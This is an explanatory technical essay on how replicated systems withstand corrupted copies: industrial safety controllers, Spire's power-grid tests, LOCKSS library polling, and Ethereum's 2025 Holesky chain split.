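The validation check compared the processors' code, and the controllers stopped when it didn't match, without trying to decide which processor was right. Stopping is safe even if all three processors are corrupted, provided their code differs and the check still works. A majority vote would not have exposed the attack in the same way. If one processor had behaved differently from the other two, the vote would have removed it and the plant would have kept running. If two processors had held the same false program, they could have outvoted the only sound one.

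But the check worked only because the intruders made a mistake. Glitches in the malware led to its discovery, according to E&E News, and the intruders apparently hadn't meant to trip the controllers. If they had put the same false program on all three processors without errors, the copies would have matched, and comparing them would have revealed nothing. Detecting the change would have required comparing them with a reference copy that the intruders couldn't alter through the update channel.

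Shutting down on any mismatch also gives an attacker an easy way to stop production. Dragos considers a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system, because causing physical damage takes detailed knowledge of the plant. These intruders seem to have wanted more than a shutdown. According to FireEye researchers quoted by TechTarget, the intruders could have issued a halt command but instead kept trying to install working control logic.

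If the attackers had succeeded, the plant would have depended on whatever safeguards the malware couldn't change. Jeffries and colleagues recommend safety logic built from electrical relays and physical safeguards such as pressure relief valves, which open at high pressure whatever program the controllers are running.

### An attacker who corrupts one copy at a time

Protecting the update channel forces an attacker to corrupt the copies separately, but this may only delay the attacker. If a system that tolerates one corrupted copy runs for ten years and the vote masks the first break-in, the attacker may have years to corrupt a second copy.

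Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung modeled this kind of attacker mathematically in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991). Their attacker moves from machine to machine, controlling only a limited number at any moment, but may eventually have controlled every one of them. The defender therefore can't rely on a fixed limit on the total number of corrupted machines and has to keep restoring machines as fast as the attacker corrupts them.

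Castro and Liskov's 2002 system restores every copy on a schedule. To defeat it, an attacker must corrupt more than f copies within roughly the time from one restoration of a copy to the end of the next.

Scheduled recovery stops corrupted copies from accumulating, but it doesn't prevent a simultaneous attack. Suppose the system restores each of four copies once an hour, and each break-in takes a day of work after the previous one succeeds. The attacker will never hold two copies at once. But an attacker who prepares two break-ins in advance and carries them out within the same hour can hold two.

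The intruder must also be unable to change the restart schedule. If a copy's own software decided when to restart, an intruder could cancel the restart. Castro and Liskov therefore gave each machine a hardware timer that its software can't switch off. When the timer runs out, it hands control to a small program in read-only memory, which restarts the machine with code it has checked. A separate chip holds the machine's private key and signs messages without revealing the key, so an intruder can't copy the key and keep signing after the restart. The restored copy then compares its data with the other copies' data and replaces whatever is wrong, much as LOCKSS, a network of library archives, repairs damaged files by polling.

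The timer, the read-only memory and the chip have to be trustworthy, but they are far simpler than the copy they protect. The design also assumes the attacker can't physically reach the machines. Each machine has its own timer, so there is no central controller that an attacker could take over to restart all the copies at once.

### Why restoring one copy takes two more

A copy can't vote while it is restarting. If one of four copies is restarting and another is corrupted and silent, only two can vote, one short of the quorum of three. The system then has to wait for the restart to finish. That pause may be acceptable for a file server but too long for a power grid's control system.

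Suppose the system has n copies, of which up to f may be corrupted and up to k may be restarting. All of these may be silent, so the quorum can't be larger than n − f − k. Two quorums of that size share at least

2(n − f − k) − n = n − 2f − 2k

copies. As in the earlier argument for 3f + 1, the overlap must include at least one sound copy, so it has to contain at least f + 1 copies:

n − 2f − 2k ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

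The number of restarting copies counts twice because each of the two quorums may be missing a different set of them. The system needs six copies and a quorum of four to tolerate one corrupted copy while another restarts. Any two quorums then share at least two copies. With five copies, the quorum would be three, and two quorums might share only one copy, which could be the corrupted one.

### Why a restored copy must be different

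Restoring a copy removes the intruder but not the weakness that let the intruder in. If the new copy is identical to the old one, the same attack will work again, perhaps within seconds.

*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes a cheaper remedy than having separate teams write separate programs. Its system, Spire, uses a compiler that makes random changes each time it translates the source code into a program. Every version behaves the same way but has a different layout. Many break-ins depend on knowing exactly where a program keeps its code and data, so an attack that works on one version is extremely unlikely to work on another. Each restored copy is a new version, so an attacker can't prepare attacks on future copies.

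This kind of diversity makes the attacker's work harder without removing any bugs. If the source code contains a wrong formula, every version will give the same wrong answer. Weaknesses unrelated to layout, such as a shared password, also remain.

Spire's copies also all ran the same operating system. Babay and colleagues warn that an attacker could use known vulnerabilities in the operating system to take control of all of Spire, even if the programs running on it varied. They therefore moved everything to the latest version of a minimal operating system that blocks most outside connections by default.

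If one machine compiles all the new versions, it is a shared update channel, as the Triconex workstation was. An intruder on that machine could insert the same malicious code into every version, and scheduled recovery would then install it on one copy after another.

### The Spire tests

Spire is a control system for power grids, developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University. In a conventional system, a central server collects readings from controllers in the field, shows them to the operators and sends back commands. A second server often stands by in case the first breaks down, but that doesn't help if an intruder has taken over the first server and it is still running.

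Spire replaces the central server with several copies that use Byzantine agreement. Each field controller is connected by a direct cable to a small computer called a proxy, which sits between it and the copies. The cable is important for making the vote binding, because a copy that loses the vote can reach the controller only through the proxy. It also means the proxy has to be trustworthy.

In spring 2017, attackers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tested Spire at another government laboratory. Johns Hopkins' *Spire* dates the exercise from 27 March to 7 April, and the first week of it went on setting up. The attackers also tested a commercial control system, which ran on a parallel network and followed the security practices recommended by the US standards agency NIST. Spire's developers were allowed to watch but not to intervene. The attackers received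 more access in stages:

| Attackers' access | Commercial system | Spire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's office network | Took control of a field controller within a few hours | Could see nothing of the system after a couple of hours |
| The control network | Blocked correct readings and sent false ones to the operators' screen | Attacked the network over two days without success |
| One of Spire's four copies, with the source code | Does not apply | Could not disrupt the system on the third day |

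Most of this difference had little to do with voting. Babay and colleagues credit much of Spire's success in the first two days to network security. They had encrypted all the traffic, blocked every connection that Spire didn't need and put messages between the copies on a separate network. SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence programme behind the project, describes the commercial system as compliant with the NIST guidelines "but otherwise undefended". A fairer test of voting would have given the commercial system the same network protection.

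The attackers first got inside a copy on the third day. Using an ordinary user's access, they stopped the copy's communications, which had no effect because the other three could carry on without it. They then altered its communications software to exploit a flaw they had found in the source code. The other copies accepted the altered software as a genuine member of the network, but the attack failed because the flaw was in a part of the program that Spire doesn't use.

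Finally, the organisers gave them full control of that machine. The attackers concentrated on the network software, trying to break the rules for sharing capacity fairly among the copies, but could not disrupt Spire. Babay and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers might have done damage with more time.

The test did not cover scheduled recovery, because Spire was running only four copies and would have needed six to restore one without interruption. It also revealed little about the value of giving each copy a different layout, because the organisers gave the attackers their first copy and the attackers never got into a second. The test therefore did not measure how much longer a second break-in would have taken, which matters most for a system that relies on recovery.

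In early 2018, Spire ran for six days at a disused power plant belonging to the Hawaiian Electric Company. This time it had six copies, enough to restore one while tolerating an intruder in another. It controlled three real circuit breakers and updated the operators' screens faster than the plant's commercial system did. The deployment was meant to show that Spire could work in a real plant without disturbing other equipment, so it didn't test Spire's resistance to attack.

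Spire can also recover if too many copies crash and lose their data. It can restart and read from the field controllers which breakers are open and which are closed. Most replicated systems have no such outside record. But the field controllers hold only the present state, so this method can't restore lost historical records.

### When shutting down is not safe

The Triconex controllers could respond to a mismatch by stopping the plant, but a power grid often has no equally harmless option. A *protective relay* opens a circuit breaker when it detects a dangerous current. If a corrupted relay fails to open the breaker, the current may destroy a transformer that costs millions of dollars and takes more than a year to replace. If it opens the breaker unnecessarily, customers lose power.

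Grid operators sometimes install several relays on one breaker and let any of them open it, which is a quorum of one. This protects against a relay that fails to respond, but it also means any single relay can cause a blackout.

*Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, by Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, extends Spire to handle this case. The design tolerates up to f corrupted relays. The breaker opens or closes only when f + 1 relays request the same action at about the same time, so at least one of them must be sound. The system needs 2f + k + 1 relays so that f + 1 sound ones are still running when f are corrupted and k are restarting. With one corrupted and one restarting, it needs four relays instead of six, an important saving when each costs tens of thousands of dollars.

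The number is lower because the relays don't have to agree on a sequence of requests. Only the latest action determines whether the breaker should be open. The design also assumes that attackers can't tamper with the electrical measurements that all the relays receive.

Sound relays may still disagree when a current is close to the danger level, especially if different companies made them. A corrupted relay can then add its vote to that of the most sensitive sound relay and open the breaker before the others would. The design allows this because it guarantees only that at least one sound relay voted to open the breaker.

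Votes also have to expire, or an attacker could record genuine requests to open the breaker and resend them later. Each request carries a timestamp, and the breaker's computer rejects any request more than about a millisecond old. The whole process, from measurement to command, has to finish within 4.167 milliseconds, a quarter of one cycle of the grid's alternating current.

Bommareddy and colleagues propose two ways to count the votes. In the simpler one, the computer attached to the breaker collects and counts them, but this adds complexity to a computer that is a single point of failure. In the other, the relays combine their votes into one signature, which they can produce only if f + 1 of them take part. The breaker's computer then checks only that signature and its time, but the exchange between the relays slows the process.

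*Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Power Grid Infrastructure* (Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues, 2022) measured the delay of this second method over a million actions. One relay was unavailable, as if restarting, and another was corrupted and repeatedly flooded the rest with messages. Both remaining relays had to vote on time, so a delay at either one delayed the result. Six actions missed the deadline, and the slowest took 7.7 milliseconds. When the researchers switched to a version of Linux designed for predictable timing, every action met the deadline, though the slowest took 4.1 milliseconds.

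A team from Sandia attacked the relay system in 2022 to test it. The system used relays from GE, Siemens and Hitachi Energy, along with a cheaper relay that ran as software on a small computer. Johns Hopkins reports that the system withstood the attack.

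## The LOCKSS library network: slow polls among many copies

LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a network that preserves academic journals. Unlike power-grid relays, which have to finish a vote within a few milliseconds, it can take months, and it uses this slowness as a defence. Stanford University started the project because libraries were replacing printed journals with rented access to publishers' websites, which left them without a copy of the original if a site closed or an article changed.

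Each library runs an ordinary computer, called a *peer*, that downloads the journals the library subscribes to and keeps its own copies. The peers regularly check their copies against one another because disks decay, intruders get in, and somebody may want to rewrite the scientific record.

In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (2003), Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues designed these checks to work for decades without central control. They avoided long-lived secret keys because such keys tend to leak over time. Without lasting keys, a peer has no lasting identity, so an attacker can invent any number of peers. Byzantine agreement didn't suit the network because there were too many peers for each to exchange messages with all the others, and nobody could guarantee that the number of corrupted peers would stay below a fixed limit.

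A faulty peer is either *malign*, meaning an attacker controls it, or *damaged*, meaning it still follows the rules but holds a wrong version of the journal.

### One poll, step by step

Each peer calls a poll on each of its journals about once every three months, at partly random times. With the settings that Maniatis and colleagues used, a poll goes like this:

1. The caller picks 20 peers at random from its *reference list*, which contains peers it has recently dealt with that hold the same journal.
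2. Each invited peer that isn't busy calculates a *hash* of its own copy and sends it as a vote. A hash is a short number that will almost certainly be different if any part of the text changes. The calculation includes random values specific to this poll, so a peer can't reuse an old answer.
3. The caller repeats each calculation on its own copy and checks whether the results match. It needs at least 10 valid votes to reach a decision.
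4. If at most three votes disagree with the caller's copy, the poll is a *landslide win* and the caller keeps its copy. If at most three agree, it is a *landslide loss*, and the caller fetches a replacement from a voter that disagreed. If more than three votes fall on each side, the poll is inconclusive and the caller raises an alarm.

Suppose 18 peers vote and the caller's copy has lost a page. No vote matches the damaged copy, so the caller takes a copy from one of the voters and counts again. If 17 votes match the new copy, the poll ends as a landslide win. A malign voter can't vote for one version and then supply another, because the caller rejects any repair that doesn't match the supplier's vote.

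Suppose 12 votes match the caller's copy and six don't. A simple majority rule would treat this as a win, and nobody would learn about the six bad copies. Under the landslide rule, the caller changes nothing and alerts the library's staff, who contact other libraries, compare copies and look for the cause. An archive can wait for staff to investigate because keeping its present copy for a few more weeks does little harm.

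LOCKSS has no central voting mechanism for an attacker to capture. The peer that calls a poll counts the votes itself and applies the result only to its own copy, so a miscount affects one copy at first. But no poll can force a malign peer to replace its copy, and readers at that library may still get a false version. Polls also can't detect an error that was already on the publisher's website when every peer downloaded the journal.

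### What the landslide rule buys

An attacker who wants to replace a sound copy without setting off an alarm needs a landslide of malign votes, which is at least 17 if all 20 invited peers vote. The table shows how often a random sample from a large pool would give the attacker enough votes.

| Malign share of the pool | Majority of 20 votes | At least 17 of 20 votes | At least 7 of 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
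| One-third | 3.8% | 3 in a million | 2.0% |
| Half | 41% | 0.13% | 17% |
| Two-thirds | 91% | 6.0% | 56% |

A peer that polls every three months calls 40 polls in ten years. If a third of the pool is malign throughout, there is a 78% chance that at least one of those polls has a malign majority, but only about a 1 in 9,000 chance that at least one has 17 malign voters.

The last column shows how much this protection depends on turnout. With the minimum of 10 votes, the attacker needs only seven, and it gets them in 2% of polls if it controls a third of the pool. The real risk at low turnout is higher, because sound peers may be too busy to vote while malign peers can always do so.

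If malign peers made up a third of the pool and always voted for the false version, about 94% of polls with 20 votes would be inconclusive and raise an alarm. The attacker that Maniatis and colleagues modelled therefore has its peers vote for the correct version until it knows that it will win a particular poll. It can improve its chances by getting more malign peers onto the reference lists that callers draw voters from.

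### How an attacker could fill a reference list

Peers find one another through nominations. Each voter names some peers from its reference list, and the caller may add them to its own. Malign voters can abuse this by nominating only other malign peers.

Suppose a third of the voters are malign. All of their nominees are malign. Sound voters can't tell malign peers from sound ones, so a third of their nominees are malign too. The caller takes the same number of names from each voter, so the malign share of the new names is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56%. If nothing counteracted this, the malign share of the list would rise from poll to poll.

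The first defence is to make every step require a lot of computing. Callers and voters have to include *proofs of effort*, answers to puzzles that take much longer to solve than to check. The puzzles depend mainly on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does. In the simulations, hashing the journal took two minutes. The caller spent 800 seconds per voter on the puzzle, and the voter then spent 800 seconds checking the answer and producing a vote. A poll with 20 voters took the caller nearly six hours of computing. This effort only allows a peer to take part and doesn't give its vote extra weight, as it would in networks that weight votes by computing power.

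New peers also have to cast a trial vote before their votes count. The caller invites some of the nominated peers into the same poll, checks their votes without counting them, and adds to its list only the peers whose votes agree with the final result. A malign newcomer therefore has to do the full work of an honest vote, then wait for a later poll, on average more than three months away, before it can influence anything.

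After a successful poll, the peer that called it removes 10 of the voters that decided it from its list, starting with any that disagreed and choosing the rest at random. This is a large turnover, since each peer in the simulations aimed for a list of about 60. It stops an attacker from behaving well for years and then using that record in one decisive vote. Malign peers have to keep doing honest work for the network to stay on the list.

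The caller then adds some peers from its *friends list* of institutions that the library's staff know personally, a step Maniatis and colleagues call *churn*. With 10% churn, the added friends make up at most a tenth of the reference list. Some friends may be malign too, but the attacker can't increase their share by nominating accomplices.

Finally, the attacker can't make polls happen sooner, however many computers it has. It can replace a sound peer's copy only when that peer calls a poll, and each peer calls polls quarterly, on its own schedule.

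Each successful attack also makes the next one riskier. A peer that has accepted the false version is damaged, not malign, so it votes for that version in every poll, whether or not this suits the attacker. If more than three such peers vote in a sound peer's poll and the attacker doesn't win it by a landslide, the poll raises an alarm.

### Thirty simulated years

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers that all held the same journal. An attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the protocol's settings took over between 1% and 40% of them at the start. It voted honestly for up to 20 years while filling reference lists with its own peers, then attacked for up to ten more years. The researchers counted the damage as irrecoverable if more than half of the peers were malign or damaged.

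With 10% churn, the attacker never caused irrecoverable damage if it started with 34% of the peers or fewer. When it started with 35% to 40%, the highest share tested, it succeeded in at most 12% of runs. Less churn made the network easier to defeat. With 4% churn, the attacker could cause irrecoverable damage if it started with around 23% of the peers. Even with low churn and 40% of the peers malign from the start, the attacker had a 37% chance of being caught before the damage became irrecoverable.

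LOCKSS offers only good odds, but they worsen gradually, whereas the firm guarantee of Byzantine agreement ends abruptly at its limit.

An attacker that started with 8% of the peers had to lurk for more than 16 years, at 10% churn, to fill 40% of the average reference list. A year of attack after that damaged only another 0.8% of the copies. At the same churn, the attacker did the most harm to readers by striking once it held half of the average list rather than waiting as long as possible, because readers kept getting correct copies while it lurked.

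The attacker started with 34% of the peers and raised a reader's chance of finding a bad copy by at most 2.7 percentage points. This figure excludes the 340 libraries whose peers the attacker already controlled, which account for far more of the potential harm. The polls kept the takeover from spreading but didn't reverse it at those 340 libraries.

The protection in these simulations came from random sampling, the landslide rule, churn and the fixed pace of polls. Proof of effort can't explain it, because the simulated attacker had unlimited computing power. The protection also depended on people. Each attack run ended at the first inconclusive poll, on the assumption that staff would then find and stop the attacker.

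The simulated attacker knew how many sound peers were voting, whereas a real one would have to guess. But it was also more limited than a real attacker might be, because it took over peers only once, at the start, and never impersonated sound peers during a poll. Maniatis and colleagues also acknowledged that they hadn't shown that its strategy was the best available.

### False alarms and forced alarms

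An alarm takes up staff time, and staff will stop responding if alarms are frequent and usually false. Random damage seldom causes an alarm. Suppose each copy suffers undetected damage once every five years, and the peer holding it repairs it at the next poll, about six weeks later on average. Each copy is then bad roughly 2.5% of the time, so a caller with an undamaged copy will rarely find four bad copies among 20 voters.

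In simulations with that rate of damage and no attacker, the network of 1,000 peers raised a false alarm every 44 days in the worst case, or about once every 120 years for a single library. Real damage was much rarer. In more than 200 machine-years of testing, Maniatis and colleagues saw only one peer with undetected errors that affected polls.

An attacker can, however, raise alarms on purpose by making polls inconclusive. Under the landslide rule, this takes only four malign votes out of 20, whereas changing a copy takes 17. In the simulations, an attacker with only a few peers needed about six months to cause its first alarm anywhere in the network, while one with many peers did it quickly. Maniatis and colleagues considered this suitable because a large takeover should set off alarms. Each alarm also gives staff a chance to identify and block the malign peers. But if staff can't find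 the cause, the attacker may be able to keep raising alarms until they stop paying attention.

### Keeping the voters busy

An attacker can also stop polls from happening without tampering with the votes. In an *attrition attack*, malign peers keep inviting sound peers into useless polls. The sound peers then have no time to vote in real ones, so random damage builds up without repair.

In the 2003 design, about 60 attacking machines could stop 1,000 peers from completing their polls. Peers would raise an alarm after about nine months without a successful poll, which was probably early enough to repair the accumulated damage. Maniatis and colleagues still called this performance "inadequate".

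Part of the problem was that a caller needed at least 10 voters free at the same time, while the attacker could waste each victim's time separately. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, by Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, describes a later design in which callers collect votes individually over the whole three months. If a peer is busy, the caller invites another and tries the first again later.

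They also limited how many invitations a peer considers. Each peer records whether each other peer has recently given it more votes than it gave in return, fewer, or about as many. It ignores 90% of invitations from strangers and 80% from peers that have given fewer votes than they received. After it accepts one invitation from either group for consideration, it rejects all others from both groups for a day. Peers that have given at least about as many votes as they received are exempt from these limits, but they gradually lose that standing unless they keep voting. This restores a limited form of the reputation that the 2003 design avoided, though each peer relies only on its own dealings with others.

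Peers don't change how often they poll when they are under attack. Polling more often would add to the load, while polling less often would delay repairs, which is what the attacker wants. But keeping the rate fixed means a peer may need several polling intervals to recover from a serious disk failure.

Giuli and colleagues simulated two years of attacks on 100 sound peers, each holding up to 600 journal volumes. An attacker flooding the peers with invitations got the most effect for its effort by following the protocol all the way through. This multiplied the sound peers' work per successful poll by about 2.5, so libraries would need spare computing capacity. But the share of damaged copies rose only from 5.2 to 6.2 in 10,000. Cutting off all communication among the peers for six months at a time raised the share more, to about 29 in 10,000.

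Those simulations kept the attacker's peers out of the sound peers' own polls, so they didn't test a combined attack. An attacker who keeps sound voters busy could also lower turnout, and a malign landslide is far easier to get with 10 votes than with 20. Giuli and colleagues left combined strategies for future work.

### How LOCKSS has changed

LOCKSS is now a family of networks that use the same technology. The LOCKSS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same three outcomes as in 2003: overwhelming agreement confirms a copy, overwhelming disagreement leads to a repair, and a split vote causes an alert without a repair. However, Rosenthal, Vargas and colleagues write in *Enhancing the LOCKSS Digital Preservation Technology* (2015) that a peer seeks a repair if a majority of voters disagree with it. If a bare majority is enough, an attacker needs far fewer votes than the 2003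 design required.

The polls have come to use fewer resources and give more precise results. Voters now send a separate hash for each web address in a journal volume, so the caller can see which file is damaged. In a symmetric poll, the caller also sends the voter a hash of its own copy, so both can check in one exchange that they hold the same content. Some polls cover only a sample of the files. They help a peer find others that could later supply repairs, but they can't establish that a whole volume is intact.

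Each peer also compares its files with hashes it stored when it first collected them. Rosenthal and colleagues treat a match only as a hint, because an intruder could change both the file and its stored hash. A match makes a full poll less urgent but doesn't replace it, so an intruder who changed both could delay discovery.

The largest network in the 2003 simulations had 1,000 peers, but real ones are much smaller. In the main network, each library keeps the journals it subscribes to. That network had nearly 150 peers in 2015, and the LOCKSS Program now lists 80 libraries. For a new network, the Program recommends at least four copies, so that three can still form a majority when one is unavailable. With so few copies, there is no large pool from which to draw a random sample of 20.

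CLOCKSS, an archive that libraries and publishers govern jointly, describes its network as 12 peers that each hold the entire collection. Each peer polls the others about a given volume roughly every 100 days, so a poll checks one of the 12 copies about every eight days. The network admits only known members, which prove their identity with digital certificates. It therefore leaves out the 2003 design's defences against invented peers, but it depends on the kind of long-lived keys that design avoided.

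CLOCKSS also has central control, which could let an attacker affect many peers at once. A central server distributes settings to all of them. According to CLOCKSS, someone who took over that server could interrupt polling but couldn't permanently change or destroy the preserved content. Staff at each host institution can reach only their own peer, and the central LOCKSS team had given up administrative access to seven of the 11 peers outside Stanford.

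Software is a more serious shared weakness. Maniatis and colleagues assumed that peers would run several independently written versions of the LOCKSS program, so that one flaw couldn't expose them all. But by 2015, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, all LOCKSS networks ran the same program. An attacker who found an exploitable flaw in it might take over far more than the 34% of peers that the simulated network could withstand.

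Every CLOCKSS peer automatically installs security updates to the LOCKSS program within 24 hours. Operating-system updates are more spread out because some peers wait for an administrator to approve them, so a bad one wouldn't reach all 12 peers at nearly the same time. Peers accept only signed updates, but the person who builds and signs the LOCKSS program could insert malicious code before signing it. CLOCKSS acknowledges that comparing the program with the published source code would reveal this only after the damage was done, and that it is hard to see how to prevent it.

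## Ethereum's Holesky test network in 2025: a majority that was wrong

CLOCKSS knows who runs each of its 12 peers, but an open network lets anyone join without identifying themselves. Such a network can't determine a majority by counting participants, because one person could run a thousand copies under different names and outvote everyone else.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a network without a central authority could tell whether two identities belong to separate computers. Two newcomers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one computer couldn't do for both, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. But a computer 50 times as powerful as the weakest one the network admits can pass as 50 newcomers. The tests also have to happen at the same time, or one computer can pass them in turn under different names. Letting members vouch for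 newcomers doesn't help, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that no large network could meet the necessary conditions in practice.

Bitcoin and Ethereum avoid the problem by weighting votes, Bitcoin by computing power and Ethereum by money. Someone with 10% of Bitcoin's computing power has 10% of the vote, no matter how many names they use. To win, an attacker has to outspend the other participants.

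### Catching up with the honest chain

Bitcoin records payments in blocks, each of which contains a hash of the one before. To add a block, participants called miners search for a number that makes the block's hash begin with enough zeros, which takes a huge number of tries. The copies accept whichever valid chain took the most work to build, and miners vote for a chain by extending it. An attacker who wants to change an old block has to redo the work for that block and every later one, while the other miners keep extending the original chain.

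Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin* (2008), calculated the attacker's chances. Let q be the probability that the attacker finds the next block and p = 1 − q the probability that an honest miner does. Let a be the chance that an attacker who is one block behind ever catches up. With probability q the attacker finds the next block and draws level. With probability p the gap grows to two blocks, and the attacker has to close each of them, with chance a each time. So a = q + pa², which gives a = q/p if q is less than p. From z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

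(q/p)ᶻ if q < p, and 1 if q ≥ p

An attacker with 10% of the computing power who is five blocks behind has a chance of (1/9)⁵, or about 1 in 59,000.

A real attacker would do better, by working on a secret chain while the recipient of a payment waits for z more blocks. Nakamoto assumes that the number of blocks the attacker finds in that time follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = zq/p. The chance of reversing the payment is then

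P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z

After five blocks, P is 0.09% for an attacker with 10% of the power and 17.7% for one with 30%. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the recipient has to wait for 5 blocks (50 minutes, at ten minutes a block) if the attacker has 10%, 24 blocks (four hours) if the attacker has 30%, and 340 blocks (more than two days) if the attacker has 45%. No wait is long enough if the attacker has half the power.

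An "honest majority" in Bitcoin means that miners who are not cooperating in an attack hold more than half of the computing power, regardless of how many miners there are. Even an attacker with a majority can't create coins or spend other people's, because every copy checks each block against the rules and rejects invalid ones. The attacker can only take back recent payments. But this protection works only if the copies' programs apply the rules correctly, and on Holesky most of them didn't.

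### How Ethereum makes a vote final

Ethereum's voters are *validators*, accounts whose owners have each deposited a stake, typically 32 ether. They vote on a checkpoint once every epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. A checkpoint becomes *justified* when more than two-thirds of the stake votes for it, and normally becomes *final* when the next one is justified.

By the same overlap argument as for quorums, two conflicting checkpoints can both become final only if validators holding at least a third of the stake vote for both. A validator that signs contradictory votes is *slashed*, which means it loses part of its stake and has to leave the network.

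Each node runs two programs: a *consensus client*, which handles the votes, and an *execution client*, which checks the transactions. Several teams write competing versions of each, so the network as a whole uses a form of N-version programming.

### A missing address

On 24 February 2025, Holesky, a public network for testing changes to Ethereum, activated the Pectra upgrade. Pectra required execution clients to read new validators' deposits from a contract whose address differs between networks. The shared specification gave only the main network's address, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*. Geth, Nethermind and Besu, three of the five execution clients, lacked the correct address for Holesky.

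When a block with a deposit arrived, these three programs failed to recognise the deposit and, according to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, processed the block with an empty list in its place. They accepted the resulting invalid block, while Erigon and Reth rejected it, and the chain split. Separately written programs had again failed on the same input, this time because three teams had missed the same gap in the specification.

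According to ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, the invalid chain came close to being final. ChainSafe develops the consensus client Lodestar, and its validators held about 6% of the stake. At 22:44 UTC, 49 minutes after the upgrade, 65% of the stake was voting for the invalid chain. By the time the execution teams had confirmed the cause, the chain had a justified checkpoint with 71% support. Similar support for the next checkpoint would have made it final.

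An unrelated bug had taken most of ChainSafe's stake offline, which may have helped to prevent this. The team hurried to fix the bug so that its validators could help the network finalise. The validators all used Geth, so they voted for the invalid chain once they were back online. ChainSafe shut them down at 23:24. Michael Sproul of Lighthouse, another consensus client, had already taken the Lighthouse team's validators offline.

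### Why the correct minority could not win

Correcting the three programs took little time, but it didn't bring the validators back to the valid chain. Three days after the split, only about 10% of the stake was on that chain, Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation told a developers' meeting, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*.

One obstacle was the rule for choosing between chains. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that a consensus client catching up with the network follows the votes without first checking the transactions. Once it sees a justified checkpoint, it ignores every block that doesn't descend from that checkpoint. Lighthouse nodes therefore could not move to the valid chain. Most of the other nodes they contacted were also serving the invalid chain.

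Slashing was another obstacle. A vote links two checkpoints, the latest justified one and the new one. Suppose checkpoint 99 is justified on both chains, and the invalid chain then justifies its own checkpoint 100. A validator on that chain then signs a vote from 100 to 101. If it later moves to the valid chain, where 99 is still the latest justified checkpoint, it has to sign a vote from 99 to, say, 105. The rules treat the two votes as contradictory because the second spans the first.

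The validator can switch safely once the valid chain has justified a checkpoint numbered 100 or higher. But that takes two-thirds of the stake, and if most validators are in the same position, none can switch first without a penalty. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* calls such validators "trapped".

The penalty is meant for corrupted validators that send conflicting messages to different copies, but the rule can't distinguish them from honest validators correcting a mistake. Validator software normally records past votes and won't sign anything that contradicts them, so operators who wanted to support the right chain had to override this safeguard.

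Trapped validators could still propose blocks on the valid chain, because proposing a block there doesn't contradict an earlier vote. By 27 February, the valid chain was producing 44% of the expected blocks, although it had only 10% of the stake. These blocks kept the chain going but couldn't make it final.

### Repair from outside the protocol

The developers decided which chain was right by checking the block against the specification, using the Erigon and Reth nodes as a reference. They then had to make their programs ignore the votes, so the Lighthouse and Lodestar teams added settings that let an operator reject the bad block by its hash, along with everything built on it. Developers also circulated the addresses of nodes known to be on the valid chain so that other nodes could copy the chain from them.

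The long split also overloaded the nodes. Consensus clients normally discard competing chains once a checkpoint becomes final, but without finality they had to keep thousands of them. Lighthouse's disk use rose from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and nodes repeatedly ran out of memory. The few healthy nodes were more likely to crash because many others were requesting data from them.

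Ethereum has a slow remedy, the *inactivity leak*. After four epochs without a final checkpoint, each chain gradually reduces the stake of validators that aren't voting on it. Ejecting a validator that never votes takes about three weeks, after which the remaining voters may hold two-thirds of the stake. But if both chains have active voters, the leak can eventually let them finalise different histories.

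The developers tried to speed up the recovery. Potuz, a developer of the consensus client Prysm, proposed that operators turn off their safeguards together and vote for the valid chain, accepting the slashing. If two-thirds of the unslashed stake voted this way for two epochs in a row, the chain would be final. Even if that failed, which Potuz thought likely, the slashed validators would leave sooner. The advice to operators changed abruptly. In the summary of its notice, the community group EthStaker (2025) told them not to disable the record of past votes, but in an update of 28 February it told them to remove it.

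Too few validators took part that day for the plan to work. On 3 March, according to *Client testing call #27, March 3rd, 2025* (2025), the network was slashing only one or two validators per block, and the Lodestar team feared that faster slashing would stop block production. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Consensus Call #152 Writeup* reports that three days later a developer estimated finality would return on 28 March.

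Finality returned on 10 March, two weeks after the split, once more than two-thirds of the validators were taking part. Validators that had to leave still faced a queue of about a year, according to Beiko's *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (2025). The developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, for work that involved validators leaving.

The same repair probably would not work on the main network, where the stake is real money. At the 27 February meeting, one developer objected that owners would never agree to have most of the stake slashed, and that users would consider the network dead within three weeks. The repair also gave a small group of developers great influence over which history survived. ChainSafe acknowledges that someone could misuse the setting for rejecting blocks, although each operator has to apply it and, at worst, those who did would split off onto a minority chain.

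### One-third and two-thirds

The outcome of a shared bug depends on how much of the stake belongs to validators running the faulty programs. The table is for a bug like Holesky's, which makes programs accept an invalid block.

| Stake running faulty programs | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | The valid chain still has two-thirds of the stake and continues to become final |
| Between one-third and two-thirds | Neither chain can become final until operators fix the programs or the leak removes enough stake |
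| More than two-thirds | The invalid chain can become final, and its voters face slashing if they return to the valid one |

A bug that only stops programs from voting is less dangerous. It can prevent finality if it affects more than a third of the stake, but it can't cause the network to finalize anything false.

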